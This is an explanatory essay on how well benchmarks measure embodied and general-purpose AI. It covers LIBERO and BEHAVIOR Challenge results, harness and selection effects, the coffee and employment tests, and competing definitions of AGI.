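# Which Benchmarks Best Measure Progress Toward Embodied and General-Purpose AI

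## What a benchmark of general or embodied ability has to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks consist of written questions. Others test embodied AI, which perceives and acts through a body, by having a system control a real or simulated robot and counting how often the robot completes the task. People treat scores on both kinds of benchmark as signs of general-purpose capability, which is the ability to do many different kinds of task, including ones the system wasn't specially trained for. A program that can draft contracts and learn an unfamiliar card game has more of this capability than even a very strong chess program.

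*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match, the percentage of answers that equal the stored ones. Nobody observes the reasoning itself, so the score measures it only as well as the word problems represent it.

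Scoring a robot requires more components. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an embodied benchmark as a combination of scenes, physical rules, recorded demonstrations, success conditions and the scripts that run the test. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a competition set in simulated homes, has 100 household tasks, seven scenes and 20,000 recordings of people steering the robot through the tasks. In each attempt, the simulator lays out the rooms and objects and sends the competing program camera images and readings from the robot's joints. The program sends back movements, and the simulator calculates their effect on the scene and sends new images. This exchange repeats until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. A script then checks the task's goal conditions, such as whether each plate is in the cupboard.

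Those checks produce two numbers, a success rate and a Q-score. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task, so 8 completed attempts out of 20 make 40%. The Q-score gives partial credit. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attempt that meets every condition scores 1, and any other attempt scores the fraction of conditions it meets. A robot that always puts away three of four plates would have a Q-score of 0.75 and a success rate of zero.

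### The tests and the systems that take them

The tests that matter most for this subject fall into three groups. In the first, a robot does physical and household tasks, such as grasping, opening, wiping and carrying things, either in a simulator or in a real room. The second group, long robot tasks, overlaps with the first, but these tasks are hard because they have many dependent steps. For example, a robot that drops the pan lid behind the stove in the first minute cannot cover the pan in the sixth. The third group requires no body and includes written exams, puzzles and games on a screen, and tests in which a model makes an image or a video from a description and a judge rates the result.

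A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns left whenever it touches a wall has a very simple policy. Most policies in current robot research are far larger, and many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which researchers make by taking a model that handles images and text and training it to output robot movements. Given a camera image and the words "put the cup in the sink", a VLA outputs the movements of the robot's arm. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a widely used VLA.

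Models are often tested with a harness, which is software that supplies observations, tools and memory. For example, a harness for programming tasks might show the model the relevant files, run its code and return the error messages.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. In BEHAVIOR's simulated homes, the 2026 runner-up completed 41.2% of its attempts (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Written tests are becoming saturated, but most robot tests are not. People disagree about whether the written or the robot results show how general AI is.

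The qualifier "for the most part" is needed because of LIBERO, a simulated test of short tasks with objects on a table and similar surfaces, and the default benchmark for VLAs. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) notes that recent models average well above 90% on it. Robots have not mastered simple handling on request, although those scores, taken at face value, would mean they more or less have.

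### A high score without the ability

Suppose a company wants to sell a kitchen robot. Its engineers steer the robot through one task 200 times, putting a red mug in the dishwasher, and train a policy on the recordings. The mug always starts within a few centimetres of the same spot to the left of the sink. The engineers then test the robot 50 times in the same kitchen with the mug in the same place, and it succeeds 48 times. The company's brochure reads, "Tidies your kitchen on request, 96% success."

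A visitor moves the mug from beside the sink to the table, and the robot closes its gripper on the empty spot where the mug had been. When she puts the mug back and asks for a plate, the robot fetches the mug.

The 96% figure accurately measures how reliably the robot repeats one motion in one room, but the brochure presents it as a measure of how well the robot tidies kitchens. Validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that the test's makers say it measures. The mug test has high validity as a measure of repeating a motion and almost none as a measure of tidying kitchens. A zero-shot test, in which a system faces a task or place without training on it first, would have exposed the problem early by putting the robot in a stranger's kitchen with no new recordings.

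Real policies have failed in much the same way. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. They tested three VLAs that had success rates above 90% on the standard test, changing one thing at a time. When they moved the objects or changed the task, success mostly fell to zero or close to it. In one trial they removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to fetch, and the arm still made the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. In another they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

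The collapse was not quite total, since π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects had moved. Singh and Kanjilal showed that the missing ability is attainable. They trained a policy on demonstrations in which they had repositioned every object at random, and it averaged 55% on the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, where the best earlier VLA averaged 11%. The new policy scores 96.5% on one of LIBERO's ordinary task groups, about the same as the older ones, so the ordinary score alone would not show the difference.

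### Four questions to put to a score

What a score is worth depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What must a system be able to do to pass?
2. Can task-specific training or a helpful harness replace that ability?
3. How much room is left at the top?
4. Does the result repeat under the same conditions for every entrant?

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard, under which a score is evidence of an ability only if every policy that reaches the score has the ability. They then built a counterexample for language understanding on the LIBERO benchmark. Their policy has about 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 7 billion for OpenVLA, a much-cited vision-language-action model. It has no component for reading text, so it gets a learned code for each task instead of an instruction.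 Tuned separately for each of LIBERO's four task groups, it scored between 92.4% and 100%, and on three of the four it came within one percentage point of the best published result. A high score on most of LIBERO therefore doesn't show that a policy understands language.

That shortcut works less well on RoboTwin 2.0, a test for two-armed robots with much more varied scenes, where the same design reached about 60%, against 96% for the best published policy. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that a candidate can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is not evidence of driving ability, though many people who pass it drive well.

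Household tests need the same scrutiny. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy also works from task codes instead of text, so its successes are evidence that it can handle objects and move between rooms, but not that it can follow a request. The gap between what a test measures and what it is taken to measure is harder to see in written tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them are a poor guide to how it copes with awkward numbers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, found that model rankings agree about as closely between benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", as between benchmarks that share a label, so the labels may not pick out separate abilities.

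A high score on SimplerEnv, a simulated robot test, does not by itself show that a policy can transfer skill from one setting to another. Entrants usually train on recordings from real robots, but the rules allow any training data. X-VLA, a policy with broad training, succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts. Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller policy for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in simulation under conditions very close to the official test's, and those policies succeeded in 91 of 96. The two results look alike on a leaderboard, although only X-VLA's could reflect transfer between settings.

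The harness, the software around a model, can have a similar effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, with one harness and 55.4% with another. With the first harness, six leading models all scored within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness moved one model's score about twice as far as the largest gap between models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led consistently and that a harness that helps one model can hurt another, so one can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed bonus.

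The more serious case is a harness that contains part of the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games, provides a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on all the public games, though its official leaderboard uses no harness. In *RoboHarness* (2026), where a language model controls a robot in BEHAVIOR tasks, the prompt for each task includes a procedure that a person wrote. A buyer gets the robot and its harness together and can reasonably judge them together, but someone who wants to know how general the model is has to ask how much of the plan came from a person.

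Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap that chance alone would likely produce. If this ratio is R, their index is exp(−R²), which is 0.37 when the two gaps are equal and 0.78 when the real gap is half the chance gap. They count values of 0.7 or above as high. The index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, regardless of how high they are. A benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% would also get a high value, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation because a better kind of model might still pull ahead. The count of 29 benchmarks out of 60 therefore includes all those that no longer separate the leading models, and some of them may be far from solved.

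A saturated benchmark can still be valid, in which case saturation means that systems have mastered the task, as the mug robot has mastered the mug. Low scores can also be misleading if the marking is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the marking for many often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, rejected working solutions.

Chance makes short tests unreliable. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 0.11, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 19% to 61%. With 2,000 attempts, the total for 100 BEHAVIOR tasks with 20 hidden test cases each, the margin shrinks to about two points either way. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Jiang and colleagues could establish from the published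 figures that a gain was statistically significant for only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO.

The rules for attempts matter as much as the number of attempts. The BEHAVIOR Challenge allows one attempt per test case, forbids teams to assemble an entry from their best runs, and limits the time for each attempt. But its organisers lacked the computing power to run every entry on the hidden cases, and planned to run only the top few. Comparing results across years is even harder because the challenge changes. The winner on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) completed 12.4% of hidden-test attempts, and the next year's runner-up completed 41.2%, but between the two the organisers doubled the number of tasks and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times.

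All of this takes more money and labor with real robots, because somebody has to own the hardware and put the objects back after every attempt. At RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robot arms. The essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena's leaderboard now flags policies whose rank is based on only a few trials.

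## The coffee test, and whether general intelligence needs a body

The mug robot failed as soon as a visitor moved one mug. The coffee test, a much older proposal, would have revealed this weakness sooner because it requires a robot to work in a house its makers have never seen. In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human mental ability, and one of them turned Wozniak's doubt into a test. Foresight Institute's blog post *AGI Roadmap meeting*, published in the days after the meeting, describes the test. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives nearly the same version.

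The robot starts outside an ordinary house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot then has to:

1. find the doorbell or knocker, or simply knock;
2. explain itself to whoever answers, and go in once invited;
3. find the kitchen;
4. find the coffee and the equipment for making it;
5. make the coffee the way the householder likes it;
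6. serve it in a different room.

The robot may ask questions, and it has to ask some, because it can't learn how somebody takes their coffee by looking around the kitchen. Nobody may help it physically.

Researchers had already studied most of the separate skills, such as recognising objects, planning a route or understanding speech. But they usually set up each problem in advance and told the system what it was. Adams and colleagues point out that in a stranger's house the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. If the only cups are dirty, for instance, the robot has to work out for itself that it needs to wash one.

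The blog post calls the coffee test a *pons asinorum*, an old schoolroom name for a theorem of Euclid at which weak pupils got stuck. By that description, a generally intelligent robot must be able to pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a robot is generally intelligent. Adams and colleagues make the larger claim that the test is an equivalent, for AI with a body, of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. But coffee was only one of their seven scenarios, and some of the others don't need a body. In one, the AI attends a real high school class as a figure on a screen, and hidden staff may handle its speech recognition if necessary.

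### Nilsson's employment test

Adams and colleagues describe coffee-making as a special case of a broader test from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the 22 job titles he sampled from an American listing, which include paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher and roofer's helper. Another of the titles, maid and housekeeping cleaner, requires everything the coffee test measures and more.

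A fraction is more informative than a single pass or fail, and it shows how much a system's score is limited by having no body. At least eight of the 22 jobs are plainly manual, so a system without a body that did all the others perfectly would score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%. This figure depends on the list, which counts each job title once, however many people do the job. A chatbot could score higher on a list with more office work.

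Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard, and answered that people do all of these jobs. He also argued for building one educable system that could learn any of them, rather than a special machine for each. But the fraction of jobs covered doesn't by itself require such a system, because a set of single-purpose machines could cover as many jobs as one machine that had learned them all.

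### The argument for physical tests

The case for testing AI with a body starts from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do what ordinary people can do. Stated this loosely, the premise is hard to reject, because people are the only clear example of general intelligence. The dispute is over which human abilities should count.

The next premise is that ordinary people can act in places they have never been. Adams and colleagues think that a ten-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in a variety of homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of other homes. This is a believable guess, not an experimental result.

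Tests without physical action, such as written exams and on-screen puzzles, don't measure the ability to correct a movement while making it. A written exam can ask how to pour from a full pot into a small cup, and a good answer shows some knowledge of pouring. But someone pouring also has to see the stream drifting towards the rim and tilt the pot back in time.

The argument's conclusion, that such tests overstate how general a system is, doesn't follow from its premises alone. An omission misleads only when people assume that the missing ability accompanies the tested ones. For human candidates the assumption is safe, since nearly everyone who can pass a law exam can also use a kettle. Examiners therefore have no reason to check, and a skill that all the candidates share wouldn't help tell them apart. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when the candidate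 is an AI, because their makers designed them to tell people apart or to judge a person's fitness for a role.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so good that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and people find it hard partly because they aren't very good at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

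The Queensland Brain Institute also observes that computers calculate at great speed but struggle to turn on a tap or fold a towel. It blames robots' poor understanding of their surroundings more than their bodies, and cites Boston Dynamics' Atlas as a robot already agile enough for housework. The gap between computers' intellectual and physical abilities remains in 2026, when many text benchmarks no longer separate the best models but the runner-up in BEHAVIOR's simulated homes still failed most of its attempts.

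If the paradox holds, a model's exam results don't show that it could cope in a kitchen. But the paradox is about difficulty, and a difficult task isn't necessarily part of intelligence. Digesting food, for example, would also be very hard to engineer. Whether acting in the world is part of general intelligence is a separate question, and two of the best-known definitions of AGI leave it out.

### General intelligence without a body

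In *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sort AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. They hoped the levels would give people a common language for comparing AI systems, as the levels of autonomous driving do for cars. They argue that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition for AGI. They do require cognitive ability, including at metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. They accept that a system might need experience in a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world, but they define AGI by what the finished system can do, however it was built.

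*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, mentions another of their principles, that a system can qualify without being in use in the real world, since laws or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use. Similar reasoning applies to bodies, since a model isn't less capable just because it hasn't been connected to a robot.

However, the framework has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. If physical ability makes a system more general, this scale cannot show the increase once the system counts as general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-grade scale in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality. On a finer scale, a model that can do office work and a robot that can do office work and housework could both be highly general, with the robot a level higher.

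Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, draw the line more firmly. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed that theory mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The definition has ten components, each worth 10% of the total score:

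- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%, with 0% for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skills and touch off the list because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors", the parts that move and the parts that feel or see. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Nilsson's employment test comes closer to measuring that.

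A theory of intelligence based on human tests may miss the everyday competence that Moravec thought would be hard for machines. Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't find an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree. Hendrycks and colleagues, who start from human tests, partly make up for this by including some very easy questions, such as what happens when somebody drops a glass bottle on concrete.

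The most persuasive argument on this side doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. Stephen Hawking could not have made a cup of coffee in the last decades of his life, and people didn't consider him less intelligent for it. If the ability to move were part of intelligence, a spinal injury would make a person less intelligent, and it doesn't. So if the premise is about intelligence, "what ordinary people can do" has to mean something narrower than everything they can do with their hands.

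### A missing body and missing understanding

Paralysis takes away a person's movement but not their understanding of the physical world. A paralysed guest in a strange kitchen could direct a friend to make coffee, suggesting which cupboard to try, pointing out that a jar is decaf, and telling the friend to stop pouring when the cup is nearly full. An AI model without a body may be able to do this too, or it may lack the understanding as well as the hands. Hawking's case shows that a lack of hands shouldn't count against a model, but it gives no reason to assume that the model has the understanding.

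Researchers could test for the difference by having a model look through a camera worn by a volunteer who does only what the model says. The volunteer would still contribute a great deal, because anyone told to "pour" controls the stream without further instructions. Success would therefore show that the model can do what the paralysed guest can do, but not that it could control a robot's arm.

Hendrycks and colleagues do test some physical understanding, with questions such as whether the events in a video are physically possible and which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. However, the zip question belongs to visual reasoning, which is worth only 2% of the total. A system with no visual reasoning could still score 98%, and GPT-5 got neither of those two points. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a critical failure, and recommend publishing the full profile of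 scores alongside the total.

Robot tests have the opposite weakness, since a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as a gripper that is too wide for a cup's handle. A useful check is to have a person steer the same robot, seeing only through its cameras. If the person can make the coffee, the body is good enough and the policy is at fault. BEHAVIOR comes close to including this check, because its training recordings come from people steering the simulated robot through the same tasks. The policy was even more clearly at fault on the LIBERO benchmark, where a working arm kept reaching for a bottle of salad dressing that wasn't there.

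*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind paper, draws the boundary differently. It proposes ten cognitive faculties and would compare AI systems with a broad sample of adults on each. It treats motor movements as a kind of output, listing them under a faculty called generation with speech, text and computer control. Three people who worked on *Levels of AGI*, including its lead author, also worked on this framework.

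Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools. A robot would then get credit for its body, much as a language model gets credit for its harness. They admit their approach has an odd consequence, which they compare to deciding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

On balance, the case against requiring a body for general intelligence is sound, but a model should still have to show that it understands physical situations. For general-purpose capability, physical tasks count directly, so a system that can't do them is less general-purpose, whatever the reason.

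### What a robot requirement does to a forecast

When AGI will arrive also depends on how it is defined. Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, has two long-running questions about this. The first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. To qualify, a system has to meet conditions such as holding a convincing conversation, doing well in a school mathematics exam and learning a video game, but it doesn't have to control a robot. The stricter question, about the first "general" AI system, requires a system that can use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

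| Metaculus question | Median, late October 2025 | Median, second half of 2026 | Middle half of forecasts, second half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI, no robot required | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI, robotic assembly required | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In the 2026 figures, the median forecast for AGI is about three years and two months later under the stricter definition. A year earlier, the gap was about five years and eight months. Nearly all of the change came from the stricter question, whose median became more than two and a half years earlier, while the other moved by about six weeks. The forecasters may have become more hopeful about robots, but we can't tell their reasons from the medians.

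The robot requirement alone probably adds less than three years, because the stricter question also has a harder conversation test and a programming requirement. The early ends of the two forecast ranges are 18 months apart and the late ends are nearly seven years apart, so the choice of definition matters most in the slow scenarios. Two people quoting these forecasts could disagree by years about when AGI will arrive while agreeing about everything AI will be able to do.

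### A robot that only makes coffee

Suppose a company records people making coffee in 5,000 homes and trains a robot only on those recordings. If the robot then makes coffee in one unfamiliar house after another, it passes the coffee test under the rules. The test is zero-shot with respect to the house, but the robot has been trained extensively on making coffee.

Adams and colleagues thought this kind of cheating would be extremely difficult. They argued that programming the movements for every coffee machine and kitchen layout would cost too much, so the only economical approach would be a robot that could learn any similar chore. The earlier Foresight Institute post adds that a company interested only in coffee would find it cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot.

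These arguments were reasonable in 2009, when the alternative to general learning was programming the movements by hand. They are weaker now that engineers can train a policy on recordings. The company in the example can pay for more recordings instead of writing a program for each machine, and the publicity from passing a famous test might cover the cost.

Its robot would still be an achievement, because it would have to recognise unfamiliar equipment, move through rooms it had never seen and handle cups of many shapes, which is far more than the mug robot could do. But it might not be able to wash the cup afterwards. Adams and colleagues' classic example of such narrow skill is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not be applied to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Developers can prepare in this way for any single task announced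 in advance, and they have more to gain from doing so when the test is famous.

Adding tasks is only a partial fix, because a system could pass with what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", in which a simple program recognises each task and hands it to a separate specialist. They propose a few dozen related, loosely defined tasks in a setting chosen from a wide class, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. They also require that the system take on new tasks without reprogramming. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so a test based on his definition would also count the amount of practice, which was 5,000 homes for the robot and is supposedly a week for the ten-year-old.

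The coffee test could easily include both ideas. When the robot is in the kitchen, the householder could ask it to do something its makers didn't know about in advance, such as boil an egg or fold a tablecloth, and show it how once. A robot trained only to make coffee would probably fail at a task that a child could probably do.

The test also needs more than one house, because a robot that fails in 20% of homes would still pass a single trial 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds in at least 90% of homes, testers would need 29 successes in a row in homes picked at random, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

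## BEHAVIOR-1K: household chores in a simulator

A simulator lets researchers test robots on more chores, and repeat each one many times, without having to find willing householders or clean up afterwards. BEHAVIOR-1K, the benchmark behind the BEHAVIOR Challenge, is a set of 1,000 everyday activities from Stanford University. They take place in 50 simulated settings, including houses, gardens, restaurants and offices, with more than 10,000 objects, according to *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

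### Choosing the chores

The makers chose the activities by surveying people about what they would want a robot to do for them. *Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that came second in the first challenge, presents the list as the household tasks people most want robots to help with.

A list made this way is a good guide to what would be useful, but less clearly a guide to how general a robot is. People presumably want robots to do the chores that bore or tire them, and a list of those chores could leave out whole kinds of physical skill.

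The challenge also uses only some of the 1,000 activities. The 2025 challenge had 50 tasks, which Stanford HAI calls "hand-selected", and the organisers added another 50 in 2026. The tasks include turning on a radio, hiding Easter eggs, chopping an onion and laying a tile floor. Applying a challenge score to all 1,000 activities assumes that the chosen tasks are typical.

### From a chore to a score

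Each activity has a starting state, a set of objects and a goal. The goal is a logical formula written in a formal language called BDDL. It uses words like "and", "or" and "every" to combine conditions that the simulator can check, such as whether a bottle is inside the fridge or an onion is sliced.

Take an invented tidying task with this goal:

- each of three bottles is in the fridge, and
- the fridge is closed, and
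- both plates are in the sink, or both plates are in the dishwasher.

The "or" means there are two ways to meet the goal, each with six conditions. Suppose the robot puts two bottles in the fridge, loses the third under the table, closes the fridge and puts both plates in the sink. It has met 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 of the six conditions in the sink version and 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 in the dishwasher version. The BEHAVIOR Challenge uses the version with the higher score, so the Q-score is 5/6, or about 0.83, but the attempt counts as a failure in the success rate.

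Real results show the same gap. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, gives results for A²-MEAS, one of the 2026 entries. On the challenge's public test cases for storing food, A²-MEAS had a Q-score of 0.8375 but completed the task in only one of ten attempts. The successful attempt scored 1, so the nine failures averaged about 0.82. These numbers fit a goal with eight conditions, of which a typical failed attempt left one or two unmet. The runner-up's system had nearly the same Q-score on this chore, 0.83, but completed it in 11 of 30 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the two systems differ, but the Q-scores alone don't suggest that they might.

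The organisers rank entries by Q-score because they consider it a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies. It captures progress that the success rate misses, such as a robot improving from one bottle to two. But every condition counts the same, whether it is shutting a door or threading a screw, and some tasks offer more partial credit than others. For turning on the radio, the runner-up's Q-score and success rate were the same in every round of testing, as expected if the goal has a single condition. For picking up toys, the runner-up averaged a Q-score of 0.45 without completing the task in any of 30 attempts. Larchenko and colleagues point out that a robot that almost attaches a camera to a tripod earns nothing for it.

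Whether partial credit or full success matters more depends on the chore. A robot that puts away five of six things has been some help, but one that leaves raw bacon in the pan has not. Neither score accounts for side effects, so a robot that breaks a lamp on its way to the fridge loses no points unless the lamp is part of the goal.

### What the simulator models

The simulator, OmniGibson, runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim software. According to He and colleagues, it models doors and drawers, soft objects, liquids and changes in an object's state, such as food cooking or a dirty surface becoming clean. The BEHAVIOR Challenge lists pouring, wiping, spraying, attaching and slicing among the skills its tasks require.

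The robot is a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro. It has a base that can move in any direction, a jointed torso, and two seven-jointed arms with simple grippers. Cameras on its head and both wrists supply colour and depth images. It has no touch sensors, so it has to use the images and the position of its fingers to judge whether it is holding something.

The robot moves in steps of a thirtieth of a second, and the simulation pauses while the policy computes the next action. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge rules allow an average of one second of computing per step, so a policy can run 30 times slower than the events it controls. For the longest task, the limit is about 10.85 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of simulated housework. Tasks have a time limit in simulated minutes, but the benchmark provides little evidence of whether a robot could react in time in a real home, where events don't pause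 while it computes.

Faults in the simulated physics can also affect scores. During the 2026 contest, the organisers had to correct how the simulator recorded whether a light was on, and one of the 100 tasks is to turn out all the lights before bed.

### The 2025 challenge

For the first challenge, the organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each of the 50 tasks, 10,000 in total, lasting more than 1,200 hours. Qu and colleagues found that about a third of the footage showed the robot moving to something and another quarter showed it picking something up. Most tasks combined five to ten different skills.

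Teams tested their own systems on a public set of cases and reported the results. The organisers then ran the leading entries on a hidden set of cases for the same tasks, and those results determined the final ranking.

The winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, had a Q-score of 0.260 and a success rate of 12.4% on the hidden set. Qu and colleagues' system was close behind with 0.251 and 11.4%, and completed 22 of the 50 tasks at least once. Five of the 18 entries on the BEHAVIOR Challenge leaderboard did not complete a single attempt on the public set.

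Results on the public and hidden sets did not always match. The winner's Q-score was nearly identical on both, but the success rate of the fourth-placed team, The North Star from Huawei, fell from 12.8% on the public set to 7.6% on the hidden set.

### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge kept the 50 old tasks with their demonstrations, added 50 new ones and shortened the time limit. He and colleagues give the official results for the first six places:

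| Place | Team | Q-score, hidden set | Success rate, hidden set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The winning team has the same name as the one that came fourth in 2025. Its lead of seven percentage points is too large to be luck, but the 1.6-point gap between second and third could be due to luck. IF1001 is He and colleagues' team. Its system and the third-placed one are world action models (WAMs), policies that also predict how the scene will look after they act. The top two entries in 2025 were vision-language-action models built on π0.5.

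Anyverse's A²-MEAS had the highest public-set result in the teams' reports, with a Q-score of 0.641 and a success rate of 45.4%, compared with 0.613 and 40.9% for IF1001. On the hidden set, A²-MEAS came fourth, with a Q-score of 0.498 and a success rate of 32.0%.

The A²-MEAS team attributes its hidden-test result to having to use a smaller coordinator, the model that watches for the policy's failures and describes how to correct them. The coordinator had 27 billion parameters on the public set, but the computer that ran the hidden test had too little memory for it. The 2-billion-parameter substitute sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily.

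This cannot be the whole explanation, because the project's policy also did worse on the hidden set without the coordinator. The project entered that version separately as Autolab, and it placed fifth. It succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the policy without a coordinator in the project's own public-set tests. The submitted policy may have differed from the one in the public-set tests, but selection is also a plausible cause. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes the public results as records selected from batches of tests, with the model and settings chosen separately for each task. If a team keeps what worked on ten known cases, some of it will have worked by chance and may not work on new cases.

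He and colleagues measured how large this effect can get. Their success rate on the public set averaged 40.9% over three fresh rounds with all choices fixed beforehand (39.8%, 41.6% and 41.4%). This average almost exactly matched the hidden result. Taking the best result for each task from all their past tests raised the rate to 55.2%, and taking the best for each individual test case raised it to 79.5%, although the robot had not improved.

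The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026. Their entry had a Q-score of 0.446 and a success rate of 27.3% on the public set. The organisers did not run it on the hidden set, so the table above omits these numbers. The entry used a single policy for most tasks and a language model for some of the hardest. The policy alone had a Q-score of 0.392.

The years are easier to compare on the 50 tasks they share. Larchenko et al. report that their policy's Q-score on these tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the newer version had a quarter less time. The system from He et al. succeeded in 38.1% of public-set attempts at the old tasks, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. It did slightly better on the new tasks, at 43.8%, so the additions may have made the benchmark a little easier. But most of the improvement is real, since it shows up on tasks that did not change.

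Results vary widely between chores around this average. On the public set, A²-MEAS completed eleven tasks every time, including cooking hot dogs, installing a modem and laying tiles. It cooked bacon in two of ten attempts and never made a pizza. Ruohan Zhang, who co-led the benchmark's development, had told Stanford HAI with a smile that pizza was one of the easier tasks. The runner-up's system also failed to make one in 30 attempts.

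The systems also fail at different chores. A²-MEAS installed the smoke detectors in all ten attempts, while the runner-up's system did so in two of 30. Many of the chores that one system fails are therefore possible with the simulator and the robot's body, and the system fails them because of its training or design.

### How general the winning policies are

Robot Learning Collective's policy can't take requests in words, which people would expect to be able to give a general-purpose home robot, because in both years it received task codes instead of text. Each code is a list of numbers adjusted during training.

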